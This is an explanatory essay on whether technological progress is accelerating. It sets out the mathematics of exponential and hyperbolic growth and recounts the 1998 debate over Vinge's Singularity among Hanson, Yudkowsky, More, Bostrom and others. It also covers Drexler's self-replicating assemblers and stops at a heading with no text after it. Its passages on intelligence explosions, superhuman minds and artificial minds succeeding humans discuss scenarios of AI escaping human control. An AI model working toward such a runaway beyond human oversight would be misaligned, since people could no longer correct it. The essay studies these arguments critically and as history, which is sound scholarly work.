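# Is technological change accelerating? The evidence and the Singularity debate of the late 1990s

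## What acceleration means and where the Singularity idea came from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually in the form of machines more intelligent than people, changes human life so fast or so deeply that past experience no longer helps anyone predict what comes next. In the late 1990s the idea had a small, energetic following among science-fiction writers, computer scientists and philosophers, and a few economists took it seriously enough to dispute it. Its followers usually argued from history that technology was "accelerating exponentially" in many fields at once, and that within a few decades it would be changing too fast for anyone to follow. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge opened *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by calling the acceleration of technological progress "the central feature of this century".

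"Accelerating exponentially" can mean that the amount added each year grows or that the percentage growth rate itself rises. An economy of 100 units that grows by 3% a year gains 3 units in the first year and about 13 in the fiftieth, so its growth is accelerating when measured in units. Measured in percentages, the same growth is steady, and the economy doubles every 23 years. If the growth rate climbs from 3% to 6%, the doubling time drops from 23 years to 12, and growth has accelerated by both measures.

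Every exponential trend meets the first description, even the growth of a bank deposit at fixed interest. A case for the Singularity based on past trends therefore also needs evidence that the percentage rate of growth has been rising, or some reason to think that it will start to.

### The shapes of growth

Five kinds of curve come up often in the debate. In the table below, x is the level of whatever is growing, x₀ is its starting level and t is time. The other letters are constants, except r(t), a growth rate that changes over time.

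| Form | Formula | Percentage growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x = a + bt | falls | lengthens |
| Exponential | x = x₀·e^(rt) | constant at r | constant at 0.69/r |
| Super-exponential | dx/dt = r(t)·x, with r(t) rising | rises | shrinks |
| Hyperbolic | x = C/(T − t)^k | rises without limit as t nears T | shrinks to nothing at date T |
| S-curve (logistic) | x = K/(1 + A·e^(−ct)) | falls from near c towards zero | lengthens; no doubling after x passes K/2 |

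Hyperbolic growth is one kind of super-exponential growth, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date T. Other kinds stay finite at every date. For example, if the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each year, x becomes an exponential of an exponential, which is soon enormous but never infinite.

A small change in one exponent separates these cases. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, takes an equation from economists who study the growth of knowledge: dx/dt = g·x^φ. Here x is the existing stock of knowledge, dx/dt is the new knowledge added per year, g is a constant, and φ (phi) is the exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, g·x^(φ−1). If φ is exactly 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the rate falls as knowledge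 accumulates. If φ is even slightly above 1, the rate rises with the stock, and x reaches infinity after 1/((φ−1)·g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate.

Sandberg concludes from models of this family that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. This is mathematically correct, but growth can take a long time to become radical. If growth starts at 2% a year, a model with φ = 2 reaches infinity in 50 years, while one with φ = 1.1 takes 500. In the first 50 of those 500 years, the growth rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%, a change that could easily be missed in patchy historical figures.

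No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail before the date when it predicts infinity. Some economists reject such formulas for this reason. Sandberg disagrees, arguing that a model can fit well for a long time before it leaves the range where it applies. He follows the physicist Didier Sornette in interpreting the infinity as a sign that an abrupt change of regime is approaching, similar to a phase transition.

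The S-curve is the sceptic's usual alternative. Sandberg writes it as dx/dt = r(K − x)x, where K is the ceiling, and applies it to knowledge by assuming that the universe holds a finite number of useful facts and that each discovery makes the next one harder. The yearly gain rises until x reaches half of K and then shrinks, while the percentage growth rate falls from the start, so whether the first half of the curve counts as acceleration depends on which of the two is measured. The early slowing is slight, since at a tenth of the ceiling the percentage rate is still nine tenths of its initial value. Anything that consumes physical resources cannot grow exponentially forever, because even a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outruns a cube. Sandberg thinks the existence of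 a ceiling is much less obvious for knowledge or culture.

### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no "knee", or place where it turns upward, though people who write about exponential growth often speak of one and tend to find that the present day sits right on it. For any interval s, x(t + s) = e^(rs)·x(t), so moving s years along the curve multiplies the level by the same factor from any starting point. A graph of the curve up to 1998 therefore looks the same as a graph of it up to 1950, with different numbers along the axes.

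The visible bend in an exponential curve comes from the choice of axes. Consider a square chart that covers 40 years of a quantity doubling every two years, with the vertical axis running from zero to the final value. The curve steepens past 45 degrees about seven and a half years before the right-hand edge, whether the chart ends in 1970 or 2026. Anyone who plots such a trend up to their own time will therefore find themselves just past the bend. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same trend is a straight line. Hyperbolic curves and S-curves do have a distinctive date (T for the first, the halfway point for the second), so anyone arguing that the present is special has to show that the data follow one of those curves or give a reason that doesn't depend on the curve.

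A fixed doubling time provides a baseline for seeing what shrinking doubling times do. A quantity that doubles every two years will be 1,024 times its starting level after 20 years, or ten doublings. After a century, or fifty doublings, it will be more than a million billion times its starting level. It never reaches infinity, because that would take infinitely many doublings of two years each.

Let each doubling instead take 10% less time than the one before: 2 years, then 1.8, then 1.62, then about 1.46. Ten doublings now take 13 years and twenty take 17.6. To find how long all of them take, add up the geometric series:

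2 + 2(0.9) + 2(0.9)² + 2(0.9)³ + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. At each doubling the quantity lies exactly on a hyperbolic curve, with φ at about 1.15. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence, used a steeper version of this arithmetic in 1996. He imagined machines that design their own faster successors, so that each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

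A quantity's doubling time can keep shrinking without the quantity ever becoming infinite. If the doublings took 2 years, then 2/2, then 2/3, then 2/4 and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but the total time would grow past any limit, so the quantity would be finite at every date. Even so, about 12,000 doublings would fit into the first 20 years. For people living through either kind of growth, the falling doubling time would matter far more than whether the formula contains an infinity.

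### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of the word "singularity" in connection with accelerating technological change is second-hand. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay for the American Mathematical Society, mentioned a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and change in the way people live. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. He gave the conversation one sentence and no date, and his wording does not make clear which man chose the term.

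In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. The hyperbolic curve 1/(T − t) has a different kind of singularity, a pole, near which its values grow without bound. Taken technically, Ulam's remark therefore fits a breakdown of prediction better than it fits growth to infinity, though he may not have meant the term so exactly.

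The British mathematician I. J. Good added a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge quotes the passage at length, including Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and his estimate that it would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Good's argument does not depend on any historical trend, because if it holds at all, it would hold even if technology had advanced slowly and steadily until the first such machine.

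Vinge brought the word and the mechanism together. In a 2001 interview, which the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* reproduces in part in its *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote a short opinion piece for the American magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote in the *Omni* piece, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This mattered to him as a novelist, because anyone who set a story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war along the way to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

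In his 1993 paper, presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge turned the image into a forecast. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he saw the creation of superhuman minds as the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technology that people would never properly absorb.

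His paper blurs the two meanings of acceleration. He calls the change an "exponential runaway", but he describes more intelligent entities creating still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales. The doubling time in that process shrinks, so the growth is faster than exponential. He relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware for his date, and that trend was closer to a plain exponential.

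### The Extropians and *The Spike*

Much of the discussion in the 1990s took place among the Extropians, a largely American circle of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence, and who argued about these prospects on an email list. Sandberg belonged to this circle. *The Singularity*, a reading list on his Transhuman Page website, includes Vinge's paper, growth equations by the roboticist Hans Moravec, several essays by Yudkowsky and a sceptical economic analysis by Robin Hanson. Sandberg told visitors that the term "Singularity" had no clear definition, and that some people thought the whole idea "technocalyptic dreaming". He also reprinted a joke entry from an Extropian glossary that gave "the Techno-Rapture" as a synonym.

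The mockery came from outside too. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1994 contributor to the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* who described the Singularity as an illness whose sufferers go around explaining how pointless it is to work in a doomed industry like microelectronics.

Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, took the idea to general readers with *The Spike*, which Reed published in Australia in 1997, according to the SF Encyclopedia. He expected the upheaval around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2030. The title describes the shape he expected the graph of progress to take. A spike represents hyperbolic growth well, but not exponential growth, which keeps getting steeper without ever becoming vertical.

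Broderick (2012) later traced the underlying expectation to the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who in 1952 set out four ways to extend the curve of human progress. It might slow down at once, go on for a while before meeting diminishing returns, continue in a straight line at its present slope, or climb for ever with increasing steepness. Heinlein held that all the known facts favoured the fourth. He did not specify whether the curve was exponential or hyperbolic, and later writers often did not either.

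### What people meant by the word

By 1998 Sandberg had sorted the uses of "singularity" into three groups. The first is the transcension, in which people become something beyond human by augmenting themselves or by uploading (running a copy of a particular mind on a computer). The second is the inflexion point, the point on an S-curve where progress is fastest and begins to slow, which is how the Extropians' FAQ defined the Singularity. The third is the prediction horizon, the date beyond which people today cannot foresee or understand events. Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas because it is so overwhelming that discussion tends to stop there, as it may when a believer appeals to the will of God.

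These uses imply different predictions. An Extropian who took the Singularity to be an inflexion point expected technology to slow down afterwards, whereas Vinge expected it to speed up. The prediction horizon also depends partly on the observer. Vinge himself used the term in more than one sense. In 1993 he described superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity, but in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, recorded in Elon University's collection of predictions from those years, he said that he chose the name because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

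In his 2010 paper Sandberg counted nine meanings. Several of them concern the growth of technology:

- accelerating change, exponential or faster, with the economy and society changing alongside (he cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil);
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of still better ones;
- Good's intelligence explosion;
- infinite progress within a finite time, a view that he says few people hold, if any;
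- the inflexion point of an S-curve;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability until a crisis forces a different dynamic.

The remaining three, which need no particular growth curve, are the emergence of superintelligence, the prediction horizon, and a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as a society in which artificial minds succeed human ones. Sandberg found that most uses of the term centre on accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He noted that the event might start with one small group or involve the whole economy, and might unfold on any timescale from that of computers to that of history. He complained that some critics assumed the word "singularity" implied a mathematical infinity and dismissed the entire subject as unphysical.

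A simple model that Sandberg builds on a sketch by Yudkowsky shows how machines could surpass humans without any acceleration. In the model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, a + bt, from a very low start. People are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own, so for years the machines seem to make no progress. Then, at the same steady rate, they cross the fairly narrow human range and go past it, to general surprise. Technology could also accelerate for a long time, through better tools and more researchers, without anyone building a mind superior to a human one. Proving whether technical change has been accelerating or steady would therefore neither establish Vinge's Singularity nor rule it out. A historical trend bears directly on the first of Sandberg's three clusters. It is relevant to intelligence explosions only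 if it shows whether past improvements have made the next ones easier or harder, that is, whether φ has been above or below 1.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that, and each measures something different. Economic models show which assumptions would produce a runaway, but not whether those assumptions are true. Timelines of major inventions cover the longest spans, but they depend heavily on who chose the inventions. Records of the performance and cost of single technologies give the cleanest numbers, including doubling times, but a chip can improve quickly while the economy around it grows slowly. Estimates of world population and output cover everything at once, but they are guesswork for the distant past. Figures on productivity, patents and research effort come closest to measuring φ itself, because they compare results with the work that went into them. Data on how quickly households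 adopt new products measure the spread of inventions more than their creation, and people's sense that life is speeding up is weaker evidence still. Finally, the forecasts named dates that anyone can check, such as the end of 2030, when Vinge's window closes.

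## Vinge's argument and the 1998 debate about it

Vinge wrote his 1993 paper as an essay, without numbered steps, but his argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades, and will go on improving until it is substantially more powerful than the human brain.
2. With such hardware, people will create minds of greater than human intelligence, most likely between 2005 and 2030.
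3. A mind that can run through possibilities faster solves problems faster, so these minds will make progress much more quickly than people do.
4. They will use some of that progress to build still more intelligent minds, and each generation will take less time than the last.
5. Therefore, soon after the first superhuman minds appear, perhaps within days or months, the world will differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

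Vinge's dates depend on how far computers were from matching a brain, which nobody knew. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years. A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years from 1992, it makes up a factor of a thousand in 20 years, by 2012, and a factor of ten billion in 66 years, by 2058. The later date falls well outside Vinge's window. He thought that the larger gap might mean no Singularity at all, because engineers would fail to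 automate their increasingly complex design work and hardware would level off early in the new century.

Vinge was more confident that people would build superhuman minds if they could. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that outlawing the work would only let someone else finish it first.

Vinge based his claim about speed on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests changes on living animals over many generations. People can simulate changes in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected another jump of the same kind because computers will be able to run such simulations faster than brains can.

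The analogy suggests that a second such jump is possible, because a new way of searching for solutions has already sped up adaptation by orders of magnitude. But a single precedent doesn't show how large the next jump would be or how long it would take. People could also ask "what if" long before their technology began to advance quickly, so the ability to simulate can't have been enough by itself. And a simulation is only as good as the knowledge that goes into it. Someone who designs a drug on a computer still needs to know how the body works, which people mostly learn through slow experiments.

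Speed also accounts for only part of the superhuman intelligence Vinge described. His main reason for expecting rapid progress was that simulations would run faster, but he wanted readers to think about strong superhumanity, meaning minds that are better as well as faster. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and he doubted that a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight, however fast it ran.

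### The thirteen commentaries

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson, an economist who was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, complained that conversations about the Singularity wandered too widely to test the idea. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998, and Hanson later selected 15 of the posts, by the programmer Hal Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

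Some of the most obvious choices for commentators were invited but did not contribute, including I. J. Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. The invited economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian did not contribute either, so Hanson himself supplied most of the economics. In 2013 Brin, Broderick and colleagues republished the discussion under the same title in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, with eight of the original thirteen commentators.

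Hanson's own commentary attacked the step from smart minds to still smarter ones. He thought some people were picturing an engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter, and who does the job faster each time because it is smarter. Whether growth speeds up in this picture depends on how quickly the job gets harder. If the first 1% takes a year and the job never gets harder, the second step takes 1/1.01 years, the third 1/1.01² years, and the whole infinite series adds up to 101 years, at which point intelligence is infinite. If the job gets 1% harder with each step, every step takes a year and intelligence grows by a steady 1% a year. If it gets 2% harder each time, the steps take longer and longer and growth slows down.

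Hanson thought that further improvement usually gets harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further schooling eventually adds less and less to what a student can do. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady pace. His most relevant example was the chip industry. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades, but chips kept improving at the same steady rate, known as Moore's law, because the design tasks had become harder too.

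This example is good evidence that better tools do not automatically shorten doubling times. It is weaker evidence about machines that replace the engineers altogether, because chip design in 1998 still had to wait for people to think, however good their software was. A fully automated design team would not have that delay.

Hanson also argued that faster thinking raises the level of output without raising its growth rate. If quicker calculation makes an economy 50% more productive, output jumps by half and then grows at the old rate. An economy growing by 3% a year would have reached the same level anyway about 14 years later. Hanson allowed that there might be an exception. He saw some grounds for thinking that larger economies grow faster, in which case a jump in size would also raise the growth rate. But that process would have been at work for millennia, so it gave him no reason to expect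 anything faster than the historical trend already suggested. (He built a model of investment to make this case more fully in a separate paper.)

Vinge did not take up either argument. His reply to Hanson was about whether people could understand superhuman minds.

Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of the Extropian movement, was sure that machines would reach human-level intelligence but doubted that anything sudden would follow. He argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have to wait for experiments and for slower colleagues. Human scientists have not managed to raise human intelligence, so More saw no reason why machines of the same level should do better merely by thinking faster. Such a machine would also need money and people's cooperation to change the world with its inventions. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.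 More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with large improvements in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries.

The time spent waiting for experiments limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose that researchers spend 70% of a project's time thinking and 30% running experiments. If they start to think a million times faster but the experiments take as long as before, the project still takes 30% of its original time, so research speeds up only a little more than threefold. Vinge could have answered that simulations would replace many of the experiments, but that would depend on how accurate the simulations were, which he did not discuss.

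Sandberg's commentary gave More some support. Sandberg argued that as knowledge grows, each development project needs more kinds of specialist, so a small group will find it hard to get far ahead of others in every field. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

Vinge addressed this point in several of his replies. He told Sandberg that new technology would be so superior, and so easy to install, that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old. He told the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure. He referred More to the evolution analogy, and added that he hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer. If Vinge was right about infrastructure, the delays More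 described would be short. But he offered these answers as conjectures, and at least one real case, the slow payoff from business computers, supported More.

Benford had raised a more mathematical objection. He wrote that any singularity becomes finite once someone adds a simple "resistive term" to the equation. For example, dx/dt = x² reaches infinity at a finite date, but dx/dt = x² − 0.001x³ levels off at 1,000. By resistance he meant that nothing works perfectly, since power supplies fail and the people left behind become envious and angry. He expected that most of humanity would take no part in the Singularity and would hardly notice it.

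Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and said he had never meant otherwise. Peter McCluskey, another of the thirteen, wanted to replace the word "singularity" because it suggested infinity to readers, and Vinge liked his alternative, "the transcendence". Benford's mathematics is correct, but in the example above a quantity that starts at 1 still grows a thousandfold, mostly in a sudden burst. Whether resistance prevents a Singularity in Vinge's sense depends on its strength, which Benford did not estimate.

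The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that people were using "singularity" for three separate claims. He called them verticality (technology will develop extremely fast), superintelligence (someone will create minds that far exceed human ones) and unpredictability (nobody can foresee what happens afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom was unsure whether a future with only the first two would still count as a singularity. More's Surge is an example of superintelligence without verticality.

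Hardware trends bear on the claim about superintelligence. For verticality, the claim that technology would speed up dramatically, Vinge relied in 1998 on the same analogy with evolution that he had used in 1993. He replied that verticality was a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

### Could people understand superhumans?

Most of the criticism concerned Vinge's claim of unpredictability. He had compared people's chances of understanding superhumans with a goldfish's chances of understanding people. Hanson replied that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and they had already learned a good deal about how minds in general work. Bostrom thought that anyone who knew what the builders of the first superintelligence wanted would know a lot about what it would do. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, pointed out that physics rules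 out some futures, since even a superintelligence almost certainly cannot send signals faster than light. On the email list, Finney suggested that people might manage with a crude model of their successors, as butterflies do with humans. A butterfly knows nothing of human affairs, but it avoids large animals, which works fairly well because some people do try to catch butterflies.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and retreated to what he called a mild form of his claim, that progress becomes qualitatively harder to understand than it was in the past. He described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly easily. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because a vast unconscious organisation would sort information for it. Intuitively, he still favoured the stronger claim. People could judge whether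 technology was accelerating without settling this dispute, because the speed of a change does not determine whether people can understand it.

### The exchange about timing

On 7 September Hanson told the list that Vinge had mostly satisfied him about unknowability, and that timing was now the central issue. He thought most people would accept that superhuman minds might appear within a billion years and create a world that is hard to imagine. But Vinge suggested that such minds would appear within a few decades and transform the world a few years later. The only support Hanson could find for this was the passage about simulations, which he paraphrased as a claim that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved.

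Hanson raised two problems with this, measuring progress by growth in world output. Progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains had not got faster. During the past century, progress had not sped up much, even though processors had become enormously faster. He added that even if faster processors did speed up progress, forecasting a date would require knowing by how much.

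His point about the distant past shows that growth can speed up for other reasons, but not that faster thinking would have no effect, as Finney pointed out that same day. The record of the past century was harder to answer, because the supposed cause was present and the effect was missing. Finney proposed that simulation tools might make no real difference until they passed some threshold of size and realism, and might then make a great deal. He gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could examine billions of positions without a mistake. He also thought that the world's computers might still be too few and too weak to matter compared with the world's brains. If computing power kept growing, machines would make up most of the combined total within a few decades, and eventually exceed human brainpower by factors of thousands, millions and billions. If they could also use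 methods as good as human ones, he found it plausible that problem-solving ability would grow by similar factors.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this could hide a large effect for a long time. Let human brainpower grow by 1% a year and machine computing power by 41% a year, which doubles it every two years. The growth of the two together depends on how much of the total is already in machines:

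| Machines' share of the total | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.04% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 99% | 41% |

At these rates, machines take about seven years to go from 1% of the total to 10%, and another 13 to reach 90%. Until machines make up a large share, even decades of rapid improvement in computers would hardly affect the total, so Finney had a reasonable explanation for the lack of an effect over the past century.

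Hanson replied within a few hours that even if total computing power mattered most, and kept growing at its present rate once machines dominated, the result would be a doubling about every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. In the table, too, growth rises to 41% a year and stays there. The world would switch from slow exponential growth to much faster exponential growth, and doubling times would then stop shrinking.

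That is still a roughly thousandfold increase in 20 years, and many people who lived through it would probably call it a singularity, whatever the shape of the curve. But Hanson accepted Finney's assumptions only for the sake of argument, and the result depends mostly on one of them, that problem-solving grows in proportion to computing power.

In his reply to More, Vinge had already described how this assumption might fail. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why AI had never reached the human level. They cited a principle he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so if hardware doubled every two years, software would improve at a constant rate, without accelerating. Vinge did not claim that the principle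 was true. If effectiveness instead rises in proportion to hardware power, Finney's explosion of problem-solving follows. Nobody in the exchange offered data to help decide which relationship holds.

Finney also suspected that economic growth might be the wrong measure. Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, and some people might race ahead while others held back, a strain he called "social shear". Hanson thought this had long been normal. In his view, there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth.

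### Vinge's two claims

Vinge answered the list on 16 September, in a message that Hanson posted for him. He said that early in the discussion he had reduced his point to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither claim is about how fast progress would be. He listed a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no Singularity as separate possibilities for planning.

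He still ranked the possible outcomes, though he said it would be foolish to bet on the ranking. First was a "very hard takeoff", a very fast Singularity, which he expected to come from large numbers of small computers working together. Second was no Singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software. Human minds amplified by machines tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and their technology into a kind of superorganism.

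Hanson replied 33 minutes later, beginning "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's concept and analysis were specific enough to hold the group's attention. Now he concluded that Vinge meant only that superhumans would bring big changes, and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend his opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come. This was a little unfair to Vinge, who had twice given a reason for expecting a fast transition. But the reason was too vague to test, and Vinge had not tried to make it more precise when Hanson asked him to.

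Five days earlier Yudkowsky had warned that this would happen. He thought Vinge's view was right but too abstract to check until someone turned it into a specific model. Hanson had wanted Vinge to supply that model, but would have settled for general agreement that Vinge hadn't supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky didn't see the point of restricting the debate to Vinge's concept, and said he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity".

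### Yudkowsky's case for runaway growth

On 18 September, after giving up on Vinge, Hanson turned to a calculation from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. Hanson called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky started the sequence in about 2035, when he expected computers to match people if the existing trend continued.

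Hanson asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on the brainpower of all humanity, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 and doubling times had not fallen to match. If it depended on the brainpower of the people designing computers, their numbers had also grown, and he believed that doubling times had not fallen to match that growth either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He did not expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

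Doubling the number of researchers probably wouldn't double the rate of progress, but making them think twice as fast would have a different effect. When the steps of a task must be done in order, twenty people take nearly as long as ten because they have to wait for each other. If the same ten people worked at double speed, they would finish in half the time, except when they had to wait for a factory or an experiment. Hanson's evidence therefore counts against the idea that more minds bring proportionally faster progress, but less against the claim about faster minds.

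In his reply, Yudkowsky agreed that the calculation did not describe a plausible situation, and said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He thought it was pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and that this kind of feedback speeds up change and carries it to extremes. He believed that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He thought the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

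Positive feedback does not guarantee a runaway. A runaway requires the exponent φ to be above 1, and earlier progress can help later progress even when φ is 1 or less. Damien Sullivan, one of the thirteen commentators, made a similar point about chips. Engineers were already using each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so the feedback loop had been running for years. He expected it to go further as computers took on more of the work, and wrote, "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

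Hanson also pressed Yudkowsky to say what he was predicting. Yudkowsky had spoken of a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power, but computers were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. Hanson proposed measuring intelligence by the income it could earn, and the speed of the transition by economic growth. Income is an imperfect measure, since work that machines do cheaply soon stops paying well, but Hanson was open to a substitute. Yudkowsky had said that he neither knew nor cared about very rapid growth in the world economy, and that only people with technical knowledge could follow the valid reasons for his forecast. Hanson thought he knew enough to follow them. He asked Yudkowsky to define terms such as "short time" and "rapidly" precisely, and asked why he could find no coherent published analysis in favour of explosive growth.

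### Which objections were answered

Vinge agreed with the objection about infinity and conceded most of the argument about unknowability. Finney gave a workable answer to Hanson's question of why a century of faster processors had made so little difference, but his answer leads to a two-year doubling time and works only if problem-solving keeps pace with hardware. Nobody rebutted Hanson's arguments that design gets harder as the easy gains run out and that a single improvement in speed does not by itself raise the growth rate. Vinge offered only conjectures in reply to More's point about delays. However, none of the critics estimated how fast design gets harder or how long institutions and experiments would delay progress, so they showed that a runaway does not follow from Vinge's premises, but not that one is unlikely.

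Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated the same questions at book length. Hanson's concluding chapters include "What Core Argument?", which is followed by Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why".

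## Why advanced nanotechnology and human-level AI were linked to it

More allowed one exception to his case for a slow transition. He wrote that physical changes would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appeared before the superintelligence did. In the same discussion, Bostrom called superintelligence and nanotechnology the two most important future technologies, and argued that whichever came first would fairly soon lead to the other. By nanotechnology they meant general-purpose manufacturing with atomic precision, not the fine powders and coatings now called nanotechnology.

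### Assemblers

Drexler described this kind of manufacturing for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). He called everything from flint axes to silicon chips "bulk technology" because it handles atoms in huge numbers at once. Even a transistor of the 1980s contained trillions of them. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually. He cited living cells as evidence that this is physically possible. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies, much as an automatic machine tool follows a punched tape.

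In his route, biochemists would first learn to design new proteins and use them as motors, bearings and arms. Proteins stop working when they dry out, freeze or get hot, so engineers would use the protein machines to build tougher ones, for example with an enzyme-like device that adds carbon atoms one by one to a growing diamond fibre. Eventually they could build an assembler.

Freitas and Merkle, who advocate the idea, reprint Drexler's description of a molecular assembler in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The assembler is a box of about a million atoms with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a molecular tape and tells the arm where to move. The arm presses a molecule against the unfinished product, and a chemical reaction bonds it in place. Drexler estimated that an arm this short could easily make a million movements a second, a rate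 that some enzymes nearly match.

An assembler placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram of carbon. Practical use would therefore require vast numbers of assemblers, and Drexler proposed that they build each other.

He imagined a replicator with several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer. By his count these came to less than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to be safe. At that size it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium. Because the copies also make copies, the number would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be 2³⁶ replicators, or about 69 billion, compared with the 36 copies that one replicator could make alone. If they consisted mostly of carbon, they would weigh 1.4 milligrams altogether, and a little over eight hours later their total weight would reach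 a tonne.

This seemed to remove the physical bottleneck. Normally, someone with a better design has to raise money, build a factory and wait. With one working replicator and a supply of chemicals, they could have the factory in a day. To make large objects, assemblers would build small blocks, and other machines would join these into progressively bigger ones. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's estimate that if each stage joins about a thousand pieces, it takes only ten stages to get from molecules to a car.

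Self-copying produces strictly exponential growth because the billionth replicator works no faster than the first. The doubling time stays at 1,000 seconds, and φ is exactly 1. Assemblers would cut the doubling time of manufacturing capacity once, from years or decades to minutes, and it would then stay constant until some resource ran out.

### What the copying example leaves out

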